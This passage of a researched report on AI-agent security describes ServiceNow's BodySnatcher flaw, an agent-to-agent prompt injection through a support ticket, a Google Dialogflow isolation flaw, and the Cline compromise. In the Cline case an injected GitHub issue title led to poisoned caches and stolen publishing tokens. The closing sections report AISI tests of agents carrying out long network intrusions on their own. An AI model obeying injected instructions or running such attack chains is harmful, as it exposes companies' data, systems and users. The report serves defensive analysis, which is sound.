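The number of organisations exposed is unclear. Costello told TechInformed, a business technology site, that "all customers were at risk" because every ServiceNow customer got the agent by default. But according to his own write-up, the agent came with the AI product, so customers who had never installed that product would not have had it. Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, quotes him as saying that nearly half of AppOmni's Fortune 100 customers used the affected applications. AppOmni has not said how many Fortune 100 customers it has, and companies that pay for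 ServiceNow security may well use more of ServiceNow's products than others do.

It is also unclear whether every installation had the fix by January. AppOmni told customers with hosted installations that they didn't need to do anything, but ServiceNow said that month, in a statement Willing quotes, that it had updated "the majority of hosted instances". The remainder may be the hosted customers with "unique configurations" who, according to the catalogue entry, received the update separately. Nobody has published how many of these customers, or of those who run their own installations, have applied it.

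ServiceNow has no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. On 14 January, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. But an attack could have gone unnoticed, because the conversation logs do not show whether the user who started a conversation was an impostor, as Costello told TechInformed. An investigator would have to notice that a request came from an unusual network address, or that a new administrator had an email address outside the company. On 8 November 2026, an automated statistical forecast listed by GCVE still put the chance of exploitation at 53%, higher than for almost 99% of catalogued flaws, though this does not mean that anyone has observed an attack.

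Costello thinks the changes of 30 October fixed only one case. Changing the secret and removing the agent broke his attack chain in two places, but a customer can still build an equally powerful agent or set up its own connection with the same loose account linking. He writes that requiring a second factor when linking accounts would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. He also advises companies to switch off agents they don't use, since his attack worked with an example agent that a customer might never have deployed or even noticed.

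### Would it have been critical without the agent?

AppOmni's main conclusion is that agents "significantly amplify the impact of traditional security flaws". ServiceNow's own description of the flaw, in the NVD entry *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* from NIST, does not support this. ServiceNow says the flaw could let an outsider impersonate a user and do whatever that user is entitled to do, and does not mention an agent. On that description, the flaw would be critical with or without an agent, because someone with an administrator's full access can create a new administrator by hand in a minute or two.

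But the impersonation worked only through the chat interface, where the older chatbot offered a short list of fixed workflows and the outsider could not read the replies. If ServiceNow had never connected agents to that interface, Costello could have sent messages under other people's names, a flaw that would have deserved a fix but would not have given control of the platform. AppOmni is right that, in this case, the agent turned a limited flaw into a critical one.

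The severity score does not settle the question, because ServiceNow rated the complete chain as if it were one flaw. It published no separate score for the linking weakness, though FIRST advises analysts to do so when they rate a chain. The 9.3 is also lower than the base score would be, because ServiceNow adjusted for the fact that the only known exploit was a demonstration. Intruder's *CVE-2026-18885* (2026) describes a later ServiceNow flaw that had the same base ratings and no such adjustment, and scored 10.0. An analyst who had found only the shared secret and the loose linking, and did not know about the route to the agents, would presumably have given a much lower score.

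It is less clear how much the agent's intelligence mattered. The agent turned an instruction in ordinary language into two database changes and carried one reference from the first to the second, which a short script could also have done. The outsider needed something that would accept chat messages and write to any table with an administrator's rights, and a badly designed workflow without a language model would also have done that.

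Still, a developer is unlikely to build such a workflow into a chatbot. Each of the old workflows had one purpose and needed only the rights to carry it out. Companies buy agents partly to handle requests that no developer foresaw, and a tool that can create any record is useful for that. The broad permission therefore probably existed to make the agent flexible, even though the attack used very little of that flexibility. Costello told TechInformed that an attacker can do more at a company that has built more agents for powerful or sensitive work.

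A serious failure at ServiceNow does not require an agent. In June 2026, somebody apparently exploited a bug in one of its APIs to access customer data (Fadilpašić, 2026, *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data*). In July, ServiceNow fixed a flaw that let outsiders run code on the platform. *ServiceNow Warns of Severe RCE Vulnerability in AI Platform* (2026), by Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, reports that researchers at the firm Defused saw the first attempt to exploit it within days of the update, although ServiceNow had no information that any attack had reached its customers. In August, ServiceNow patched three more flaws with the maximum severity score, two of which could let an attacker run code (Arghire, 2026, *ServiceNow Patches 3 Critical Code Injection Vulnerabilities*).

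No published description of these flaws involves tricking or commanding an agent. Each flaw was severe on its own, because an outsider who can run code on the platform doesn't need an agent to create records. By contrast, a security team could have examined BodySnatcher's parts one at a time and reasonably given each a low priority.

### What AppOmni showed and what it inferred

Costello showed that someone with no account could become an administrator of a ServiceNow installation. Several reports claimed more than this. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026), for example, describes an intruder creating an AI agent that had raised privileges and could reach external environments. In AppOmni's published demonstration, Costello created a user account using an agent that ServiceNow had supplied, not one he had created. The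 demonstration ended when he logged in to ServiceNow.

The attack very likely would have worked on other customers, though this is also an inference. They had the same secret, the same loose linking and the same agent, and only the email address of someone with enough rights differed between companies. CISA judged that attackers could automate the exploit. BodySnatcher is therefore a level 2 exposure, but not a level 2 failure, because nobody is known to have used it. Costello told The Stack that the companies using these agents tend to be large banks, drug makers and technology providers, and that a hacker would only have to get into several of the biggest to reach most of the data.

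The evidence for harm beyond ServiceNow is weaker. In *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026), a January summary of press reports, ThaiCERT warned that the flaw raised the risk to connected systems and of a compromise on the scale of a supply chain. That is plausible, since companies connect ServiceNow to a lot of other software, but AppOmni published no test of it. The official ratings disagree on whether the damage spreads, and neither comes with an explanation. ServiceNow's score under CVSS 4.0 counts high damage to other systems, while the NVD's score of 9.8 under the older version 3.1 treats the damage as staying within ServiceNow.

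The best independent support comes from *When it Snows it Pours* by MDSec, a British security firm that attacks companies with their permission. It reports that MDSec's testers have repeatedly used access to a client's ServiceNow installation to gain full control of the client's IT systems, without using AI agents. MDSec also says that BodySnatcher, as the firm understands it, could have provided that initial access. An attacker who had used BodySnatcher could therefore quite possibly have gone on to cause a level 1 failure, but would have needed the agent only to get in. MDSec's tests concern single organisations and give no evidence about level 3.

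AppOmni sells security for this kind of software, and its write-up ends by promoting a product that protects ServiceNow's agents. AppOmni calls BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date" but doesn't compare it with any others. The technical account is more credible than that claim, because ServiceNow itself credited Costello with the discovery, rated the problem critical and fixed it within a week. ServiceNow sells agents, so it also has a commercial reason to leave the agent out of its description.

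## Ordinary permissions that reached other agents: ServiceNow and Google

ServiceNow accepted that BodySnatcher was a flaw and fixed it within a week. In November 2025, before BodySnatcher was public, AppOmni published another of Costello's attacks on ServiceNow's agents, but ServiceNow replied that the product was working as intended. The attacker in this case was an ordinary user, logged in under their own name, who wrote a support ticket.

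### How a support ticket reached a second agent

The agents in Now Assist, which ServiceNow (2026) began renaming Otto in July, can find and call one another without a developer linking them in advance. In ServiceNow's example of a password reset, one agent interprets the request, another verifies the account, a third runs a security check and a fourth resets the password. In the background, one component assigns tasks and another searches for the most suitable agent.

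According to AppOmni, this depended on three settings, all on by default. Both language models that customers could choose supported it. ServiceNow automatically put agents in the same team if a customer published them to the same chat channel, and it marked each newly published agent as discoverable by other agents. Customers could change these settings, but Costello writes that they often did not realise their agents were in a team.

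For his test, Costello set up two agents that came with the product. One read and summarised support tickets. The other could read, create and update tickets and similar records. He made both available only to an administrator, then created a user who could create tickets but not read anyone else's. As that user, he created a ticket and used its description to tell any agent reading it to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into it. When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with the new ticket, it followed the instruction, using the second agent to help. The user could then read the restricted text in their own ticket.

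ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. AppOmni does not report how many attempts the attack took, so the attack's reliability is unclear.

The second agent was more powerful than the first only because of its tools. Both ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the conversation, not those of the ordinary user who had written the ticket. The first agent therefore had administrator rights when it read the ticket, but its tools could only read and summarise. Calling the second agent gave it a way to write. If the ordinary user had started the conversation, the second agent would have had only that user's rights, and ServiceNow's access rules should have blocked the copying.

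Costello also got an agent to make an ordinary user an administrator and to email the contents of records to an outside address. AppOmni describes these tests only briefly. The first is more serious because it would have given an attacker the same control as BodySnatcher. Many companies let every employee open a support ticket, so the attacker would have needed very little access to start.

They would also have needed someone with higher rights to run an agent on the ticket, and the agents' tools to work without asking for approval. AppOmni says the attack succeeds only if the tools are fully autonomous, which is not one of the three defaults it lists. An approval step would have been more useful here than in BodySnatcher, where the platform asked the impostor to approve their own requests. Here, the real administrator would have been asked to approve a change to a ticket after requesting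 only a summary, though a busy administrator might still have approved it.

AppOmni also advises customers to split their agents into small teams, each with only the agents needed for one task. If any agent in a team of ten can call any other, there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible calls. Splitting the same agents into five teams of two reduces that to ten. An agent that reads strangers' text can still follow a malicious instruction in it, but it can reach only one other agent instead of nine.

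### Intended, then changed

The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello as saying that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings. ServiceNow agreed that the behaviour was expected and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. More generally, ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* says that the agents operate securely "within the boundaries you define", which leaves much of the work of securing them to the customer.

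Soon afterwards, ServiceNow added role masking in its December 2025 release, according to Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, who wrote that customers had to configure it for their agents. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* explains that an agent now gets only those of the user's roles that are also on a list approved for that agent. If an administrator has roles A, B and C and the list for a ticket agent contains B and D, the agent runs with only B. Chen does not mention AppOmni, and ServiceNow may have planned the feature before it heard from Costello.

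Role masking would probably have stopped an agent from creating an administrator, unless someone had put the necessary role on the agent's list. It might not have stopped an agent from copying the restricted ticket, because an agent that manages tickets needs a role that lets it read and change them. Customers can also let an agent run under its own account with fixed rights, and role masking does not apply to those agents.

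In March 2026, ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* gave a severity score of 5, or medium, to leaving role masking off, because agents then inherit all the roles of whoever calls them. That was the default behaviour when AppOmni published its finding, and ServiceNow had described it as intended a few months before scoring it as a security risk. The score covers only the inherited rights, not the way agents find one another. Role masking is on by default, but it is off if the setting is missing from an installation.

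### One edit permission at Google

Dialogflow CX is Google's platform for building customer service chatbots and voice assistants, which Google calls agents. Google introduced code blocks in April 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Dialogflow release notes*. Code blocks let a developer add small programs to an agent, for instance to check what a customer has typed.

*Rogue Agent* (2026), by the data security firm Varonis, reports that Google ran these programs in an environment that customers could neither see nor control. All the agents with code blocks in one project (a customer's container for related cloud services) shared that environment, with no effective separation between them. Someone with permission to edit a single agent could add a program that altered the shared software. The altered software then ran whenever any other agent used its own code.

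Varonis found that an attacker could use this to read customers' conversations and make the chatbots send messages, such as a request to log in again. The attacker could then undo the edit to the first agent, so the customer's control panel would look normal while the altered software kept running.

The researchers found two smaller problems in the same environment. It could connect freely to the internet, even if the customer had set up Google's barrier against data leaving its cloud services. It also exposed a credential for a Google-managed account. That account had few rights, and Varonis only speculates about what an attacker could have done with more. Varonis ran its tests in its own Google Cloud environment and did not show that an attacker could get from one customer's project into another's.

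The attack worked only against organisations that used code blocks, and the attacker needed permission to edit an agent that had one. The Hacker News (2026) concludes that the realistic attacker was a malicious employee or someone with a stolen developer account. Varonis writes at one point that attackers could control every agent in a project, but its description of the shared environment covers only agents with code blocks.

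Varonis reported the problem in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and finished the work in June. A Google spokesperson said there was "no known indication of customer compromise" and that customers did not need to do anything, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). Varonis knows of no attacks either. But Google's logs did not record the change to the shared software, so an attack could easily have gone unnoticed. The edit to the first agent did leave traces, and Varonis says both companies recommend checking past edits for anything suspicious.

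Nobody had to trick a language model in this attack, and no agent chose any of the steps. The same thing could have happened on any service that runs several programs in one environment without isolating them properly. The agents mattered because people give them sensitive information. Companies use Dialogflow for banking and health care, and a customer already talking to a bank's chatbot may well type in a password when prompted for one.

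### Does it count as a flaw if every step is allowed?

The CVE Program runs the public catalogue of flaws, and its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability partly as conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The current version took effect in August 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions, but its definition is still a useful test. The test depends on what the attacker ends up able to do, so a chain of permitted steps can still violate a policy.

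ServiceNow's access rules barred Costello's ordinary user from reading the restricted ticket, but the user ended up reading it, which looks like a violation of an explicit policy. The administrator had asked for help with a ticket and never decided to copy anything. ServiceNow's best defence is that the administrator was allowed to read the restricted ticket and change the other one. Nobody would blame the software if an administrator pasted confidential text into the wrong ticket by hand. But the defence works only if everything an agent does counts as the decision of the person who started it, even when the agent is following someone else's instructions.

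Google's case is easier to judge, because a customer could limit edit access to one agent and the attack broke that limit. Google Cloud's *Access control* describes edit access as permission to create, delete, edit and read resources, and a developer who can edit code blocks can run code. Changing the software behind the other agents was never permitted, but Google had failed to prevent it.

Google fixed the problem but, according to The Hacker News, did not give it a CVE number. It did give numbers to two other Dialogflow flaws. NVD's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025) describes one that let a developer who could edit one kind of connection extend their rights from an agent to the project. Google scored it 8.7. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the other, which potentially let users with certain roles take over a project by importing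 a file. It has a score of 9.4. Google fixed both without customers having to do anything, so the lack of required customer action cannot explain why the first problem has no number. Neither Varonis nor Google's statement to Axios gives a reason.

Under the CVE rules, the organisations that assign CVE numbers should generally count an insecure default setting as a vulnerability, especially if it is poorly documented or leads to surprising behaviour. They may make an exception for a default that is consistently well documented and widely known. If an authorised user has changed a well-documented setting to something less safe, they should not count the result as a vulnerability in the product.

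Under these rules, it was fairly reasonable to call ServiceNow's defaults a vulnerability in November 2025, since customers often did not know that their agents were in a team. It became less reasonable once ServiceNow improved its documentation, though the software's behavior did not change. The requirement for autonomous tools also complicates the classification, because a customer who chose to remove human approval would bear part of the responsibility.

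Software makers often decide first whether a problem in their own product is a vulnerability. If a maker decides it is not, the person who found the problem can dispute this, and for problems that are already public, a higher body in the programme must decide. The rules also tell organisations to assign a number if they cannot reach a clear decision. A problem without a number is missing from the lists of scored flaws that security teams use, even if the documentation warns about it.

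Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, had a similar feature that let other agents connect to a new agent by default. Researchers at Zenity Labs found that a malicious agent could connect to a more privileged one and use its abilities, such as sending email. In ZDNET's *Microsoft and ServiceNow's exploitable agents reveal a growing — and preventable* (2026), Microsoft defends the default, saying that "turning them off universally would break core scenarios" for customers. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury told ZDNET, "It isn't a vulnerability", but called it "an unfortunate mishap that creates risk". He was working with Microsoft on a better design.

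### Vendor or customer

Only Google could have separated the agents in its shared environment. Customers could have given fewer people permission to edit agents, but they could not have known that permission to edit one agent gave power over the others.

Responsibility is more divided at ServiceNow. The customer knows which agents need to work together and whose text they will read. ServiceNow knows how the agents find one another and can change a default for everyone, whereas thousands of customers would each have to discover the setting themselves. It therefore makes sense for the vendor to ship agents that cannot call each other and let customers connect the ones they need. Microsoft's objection has merit because some customers buy these products for agents that work together without setup. But a customer who needs a connection will quickly notice that it is missing, while connections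 that nobody needs may never be noticed.

Government agencies from five countries take a similar view in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They ask developers to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and vendors and operators to isolate agents and choose safe defaults. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, failures come from the way the agents are connected, "not from a single bug". They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, which would rule out many banking and health care chatbots built with Dialogflow.

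ServiceNow has since made its defaults somewhat safer. By May 2026, according to ServiceNow's *Deny-by-default ACL configuration*, the platform refused access to any agent that had no access rules. But this applies to freshly reset installations, so companies already using the agents may still have to find and tighten the older settings themselves.

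## The Cline package compromise of February 2026

The attacks on ServiceNow's and Google's agents have no known victims. But in February 2026, an attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, which was downloaded about 4,000 times. The attacker probably started with a bug report that an AI agent read.

Cline uses a language model to write code and run commands on a developer's computer. It comes as an extension for code editors and as a program, the Cline CLI, which developers download from npm, a public registry of software packages. The project's source code is on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a bug by opening an "issue", a public post with a title and description. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent running on Anthropic's Claude to read each new issue and give a first response.

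The agent ran on GitHub Actions, a service that automates a project's routine work. When an event occurs, such as someone opening an issue, the service starts a temporary computer and runs a list of steps on it. Cline also used GitHub Actions to build and publish an experimental version of its software every night. In a system like this, a change made on one temporary computer can end up in software on thousands of other computers without anyone reviewing it.

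### From a public post to a release

The two jobs had different purposes but shared a cache because they belonged to the same project. A cache stores downloaded components so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) described how a stranger could use the shared cache to get from one job to the other.

The stranger opens an issue with a prompt injection in its title. The agent reads the title and runs the stranger's chosen program on the temporary computer. That program replaces files in the shared cache. Overnight, the release job loads and runs the altered files while it holds the tokens for publishing Cline. The altered files send the tokens to the stranger, who can then publish a version of Cline after making only one public post.

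None of these weaknesses would have let an attacker do much harm by itself. If the agent had been able only to read and label issues, a stranger could have got a bug report mislabelled or provoked a silly reply. Cline had also given the agent a tool for running any command, which it did not need for sorting bug reports, and had set it to respond to every GitHub user. Even so, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the job could only read the project's code and edit its issues. Khan found that the only secret the agent could reach directly was the key Cline used to pay for Claude. An attacker who stopped there could have vandalised the bug tracker and run up Cline's bill for Claude.

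The shared cache was a standard feature of GitHub Actions. Any job on a project's main branch can write to it, but a stranger first needs a way to run code in one of those jobs. The agent's job also did not have permission to delete or overwrite files already in the cache. In November 2025, GitHub switched from clearing overfull caches once a day to clearing them immediately, which Khan says made it much easier to replace genuine files with others. Cline installed its agent a month later.

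The release job needed a token to publish, and a token that worked only for the experimental version would have put only that version's testers at risk. But npm ties this kind of token to a package, and Cline published its experimental and normal versions under the same package name, so the same token could publish either. The registries for editor extensions tie tokens to the publisher, with the same result. Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, but a thief with the token could skip that step by publishing directly to the registry.

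### The unanswered reports

Khan reported the problem on 1 January through GitHub's private channel and by email. He emailed a Cline developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed the company again on 7 February. The only response was a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

By then, somebody else had probably used the attack. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Zenity's co-founder, Michael Bargury (2026), reconstructed the events from an archive of public GitHub activity. An unknown account had posted an issue with an injected instruction in its title on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's article. Khan had tested the attack safely on a copy of the project but left the copy public, and Bargury concludes that the account took the method from it. Between 31 January and 3 February,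 Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of a tampered cache.

This evidence is circumstantial. Khan calls the agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm that the attacker used it, and Cline's post-mortem describes only what an attacker could have done. Still, the January issue makes it very likely that the attacker used the agent. It also means that the attacker did not get the idea from Khan's article, though they may have gotten it from his public test copy.

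After the article appeared, Cline replaced the exposed tokens for the editor extensions, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working. Staff checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for npm and one of the editor registries. He passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced every token and that the old ones no longer worked. Cline later said this was true of the editor registries but not of npm.

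At 3.26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, eight days after Khan's article, somebody used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the Cline CLI. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security firm StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes later, partly because it came from an ordinary user account instead of Cline's automated system. Cline published a clean version at 11.23 a.m. and deprecated the unauthorised one at 11.30, according to the official OSV advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). It had been available for about eight hours.

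### What the release did

The release added one instruction, which installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that can operate a computer for its user. Cline compared the rest of the package with the previous version and found the program identical. The editor extensions did not change.

Neither Cline nor Khan says how many people installed the release. StepSecurity's figure of about 4,000 is for downloads, and the number of computers may be lower, since a build system can download the same package many times. The figure is plausible, because Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, gives 418,545 downloads of the package over about 30 days, or roughly 4,650 every eight hours on average. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

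Security firms disagreed about the danger. Likhith calls OpenClaw a particularly dangerous payload because it can run commands, read stored passwords and stay active in the background, and because older versions had a serious flaw. Plate, of the security firm Endor Labs, rates the impact as low. He notes that the release did not start OpenClaw's background service, and writes that the attack has "more the character of a prank than a serious attack". Plate's view fits the facts better, because the release fetched the latest version of OpenClaw, which should already have contained the fix for the earlier flaw, and none of these accounts reports that the attacker took control of anyone's computer.

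The damage was limited only because the attacker chose to install a mostly harmless program. A reader commented on LWN (2026), a Linux news site, that someone who can run a script during installation can presumably install anything, including remote-control software.

The official advisory rates the incident as low severity, while Bargury writes that "this is as high as it gets". The advisory covers only the release of 17 February, for which a low rating is fair, whereas Bargury is judging the theft of the right to publish Cline. Until 9 February, the thief may also have held working tokens for the editor extensions. Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installs, and Khan warned that a malicious update would have run for every developer whose extension updated automatically. Cline checked every release since 21 December and found no other unauthorised one. The incident was therefore a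 level 2 failure that did little damage but could have done far more.

Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter giving a demonstration. The day before the January issue was posted, the account that posted it had attacked a test project at the software company New Relic that invited bug hunters to try. A demonstration would explain the harmless payload, but it would not obviously need thousands of downloads by strangers. Nobody has proved that the same person was behind the January issue and the February release.

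### The agent or the token?

If Cline had deleted the right token on 9 February, the release of 17 February would have failed. But the thief had probably had the token for about a week by 9 February and could have published at any time. The mistake explains why the token still worked on 17 February, but not how an outsider got it. Acting on Khan's first report would have prevented the theft, because the January attack came almost four weeks after that report.

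The npm token was also unnecessary. Plate notes that Cline had already set up a safer method, in which the build system gets a short-lived credential for each release, but had apparently not switched off the old method. Like the tokens stolen from Drift's customers, the npm token was a standing credential.

Trivy, an open-source security scanner maintained by Aqua Security, had a worse outcome after a similar mistake. Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that attackers stole a privileged token in late February through a misconfigured build system. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used their remaining access to publish a version of Trivy that collected passwords and keys from the computers it ran on. Aqua removed it within about three hours, but the attackers returned on 22 March. Aqua's account mentions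 no AI agent in the build system, so incomplete revocation can cause serious harm without one.

The agent at Cline let a stranger run commands, which no maintainer would knowingly build a bug tracker to do. Cline's post-mortem calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run any command on the machine. As at ServiceNow, the attack needed very little of the agent's flexibility. In Khan's account, the agent only has to install one program. It does not have to discover the cache or work out which token is valuable, and Khan had already released a free tool that automates the cache step.

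Attackers have also tampered with shared caches without using an agent. In May 2026, InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) described how intruders published 84 malicious versions of TanStack packages in six minutes. They combined a tampered cache with an unsafe build job and stole a token while a job was running. Short-lived credentials may not stop that kind of theft, though they would have stopped anyone from using Cline's token two weeks later. After its own compromise, Cline moved npm publishing entirely to short-lived credentials and stopped its release jobs from using the cache.

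The agent was a major cause of the theft, and the failed revocation was a major cause of the release. Without the agent, an outsider would have needed another way into the build system, such as a compromised maintainer or a malicious code contribution. But tricking the agent would have achieved little without the shared cache and the powerful token.

### How common is this arrangement?

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of GitHub in September 2026 found about 30,300 automation files that referred to the Claude tool Cline had used. The researchers built temporary projects on GitHub and attacked the agents there, because simulations missed most of the attacks that worked on the real service. The best of three simulators classed 10 of 14 successful attacks as safe, mainly because it lacked details such as where the build system stores its credentials.

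Isbarov and colleagues tested nine models, all older than today's strongest. Most of the newer ones ignored malicious instructions in issues and in the descriptions of proposed code changes. The three Claude models resisted all four of these attacks, but Khan's instruction had worked on another Claude model, Opus 4.5, every time he tried it. The researchers ran each attack only five times, and they calculate that an attack that failed all five times could still have a success rate as high as 43%. The results are therefore weak reassurance for a public project, which anyone can attack repeatedly.

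Seven of the nine models also followed malicious instructions that an outsider had put in a configuration file as part of a proposed change. The software around the model loads such a file as if the project's owner had written it, so the model cannot distinguish an outsider's instructions from the owner's. Restricting the agents' tools cut the number of successful attacks from nine to five, but also prevented one of five legitimate tasks. Four of the remaining attacks caused the agent to overlook a problem in the code, which doesn't require running a command.

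Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, looked for similar weaknesses in 13,392 automation files that use AI. They confirmed 496 cases, about 4%, in which an outsider's text could influence an agent or the steps after it. Many may be minor. In their main example, adapted from the project for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, the text could affect which labels an issue received. They also examined 1,033 ready-made AI components for GitHub Actions and found that only 21 had an explicit setting for who could start them. Cline's component had such a setting, but Cline had configured it to allow everyone.

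Cline's silence was not unusual either. Wang and colleagues prioritized reporting 187 previously unknown cases and had received 26 replies by publication.

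## How far agents get through a long attack: simulated networks and a 2025 espionage campaign

At Cline, the agent only had to run one program for an attacker who had planned the remaining steps. An agent that carries out an attack itself has to find each step, connect it to the next and recover when something fails, often over many hours. Most of the evidence on whether agents can do this comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks that people or programs can attack without harming anyone.

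### Thirty-two steps through a company network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a range called The Last Ones. It imitates a company network with about 20 computers in four separate parts, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The agent starts with access to the network and works alone. The attack has 32 steps, and an agent solves the range only if it completes them all and takes over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

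*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours for the attack, instead of 20. In it, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. No model finished the attack. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, which would take an expert about six of the 14 hours. The remaining ten steps would take an expert about three times as long each, on average.

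Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no point at which extra tokens stopped helping. An attacker can raise the budget without extra skill and for little money, since a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that it had solved the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's May follow-up, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reported that a newer version of the model had solved it in six of ten. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in three of ten. The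 samples are small, and the difference between three successes and six could be chance.

Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase an agent's chance of finishing a 32-step attack. If all the steps were independent and equally hard, an agent that got through each one 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its runs. At 98.4%, it would finish 60%. In practice, some steps are harder than others, and an agent may fail every run at the same step until a newer model gets past it.

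The Last Ones has no security staff or defensive software, and an agent loses nothing by setting off alarms. A failed attempt carries no risk of a lockout, unlike in the toy calculation of repeated tries. A completed run therefore shows that an agent can find and connect the steps, but not that it could do so unnoticed. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the NCSC thought in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, reported that agents left warning signs when they faced defences. It also found that their results varied a lot between runs and that they struggled with long chains after getting in. Both judgements predate the models that solved AISI's next range.

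### A range with no planted route

AISI's designers planted a route for agents to find in The Last Ones, but none in Zero Energy, their hardest range so far, which they spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate networks for office work, administration and research. The company signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on its computers looks for signs of attack. An agent starts with a connection to the network but no account. It must gain administrator control of the research network's Windows computers and prove this by recovering the stored form of an administrator's password.

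On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

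The agents did more than run existing tools. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. The agents on Zero Energy worked out a new route without human help, whereas the Morris worm could use only the methods its author had given it.

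AISI lists many reasons for caution. It switched off the models' safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to investigate alerts or respond to attacks. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and tidy, without the cloud services most companies use. An error in the router's settings let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers.

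Some of these differences would help a real attacker, because real companies have old software, careless users and configuration errors. The router error is an example of a small mistake that removes a step from a chain. The missing security team is a more serious gap, because a good team could well notice an attack that lasts 15 hours. But not every company has people watching at night, and even Cloudflare learned of the theft of its Salesforce data six days late, from its suppliers.

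The private testing firm Irregular also found a large improvement between the same two generations of models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were also much cheaper, assuming both models cost the same per token.

AISI has also had models search a real system, its own staging cloud, where developers try out software before releasing it. One model found a chain of five steps that would let an ordinary user reach other users' data and running programs. Finding the chain cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is close to the problem that severity scores leave unsolved, since nobody had planted the five steps or told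 the model that they fitted together. Defenders can also run the same search, before an attacker gets an account.

### ExploitGym: one flaw at a time

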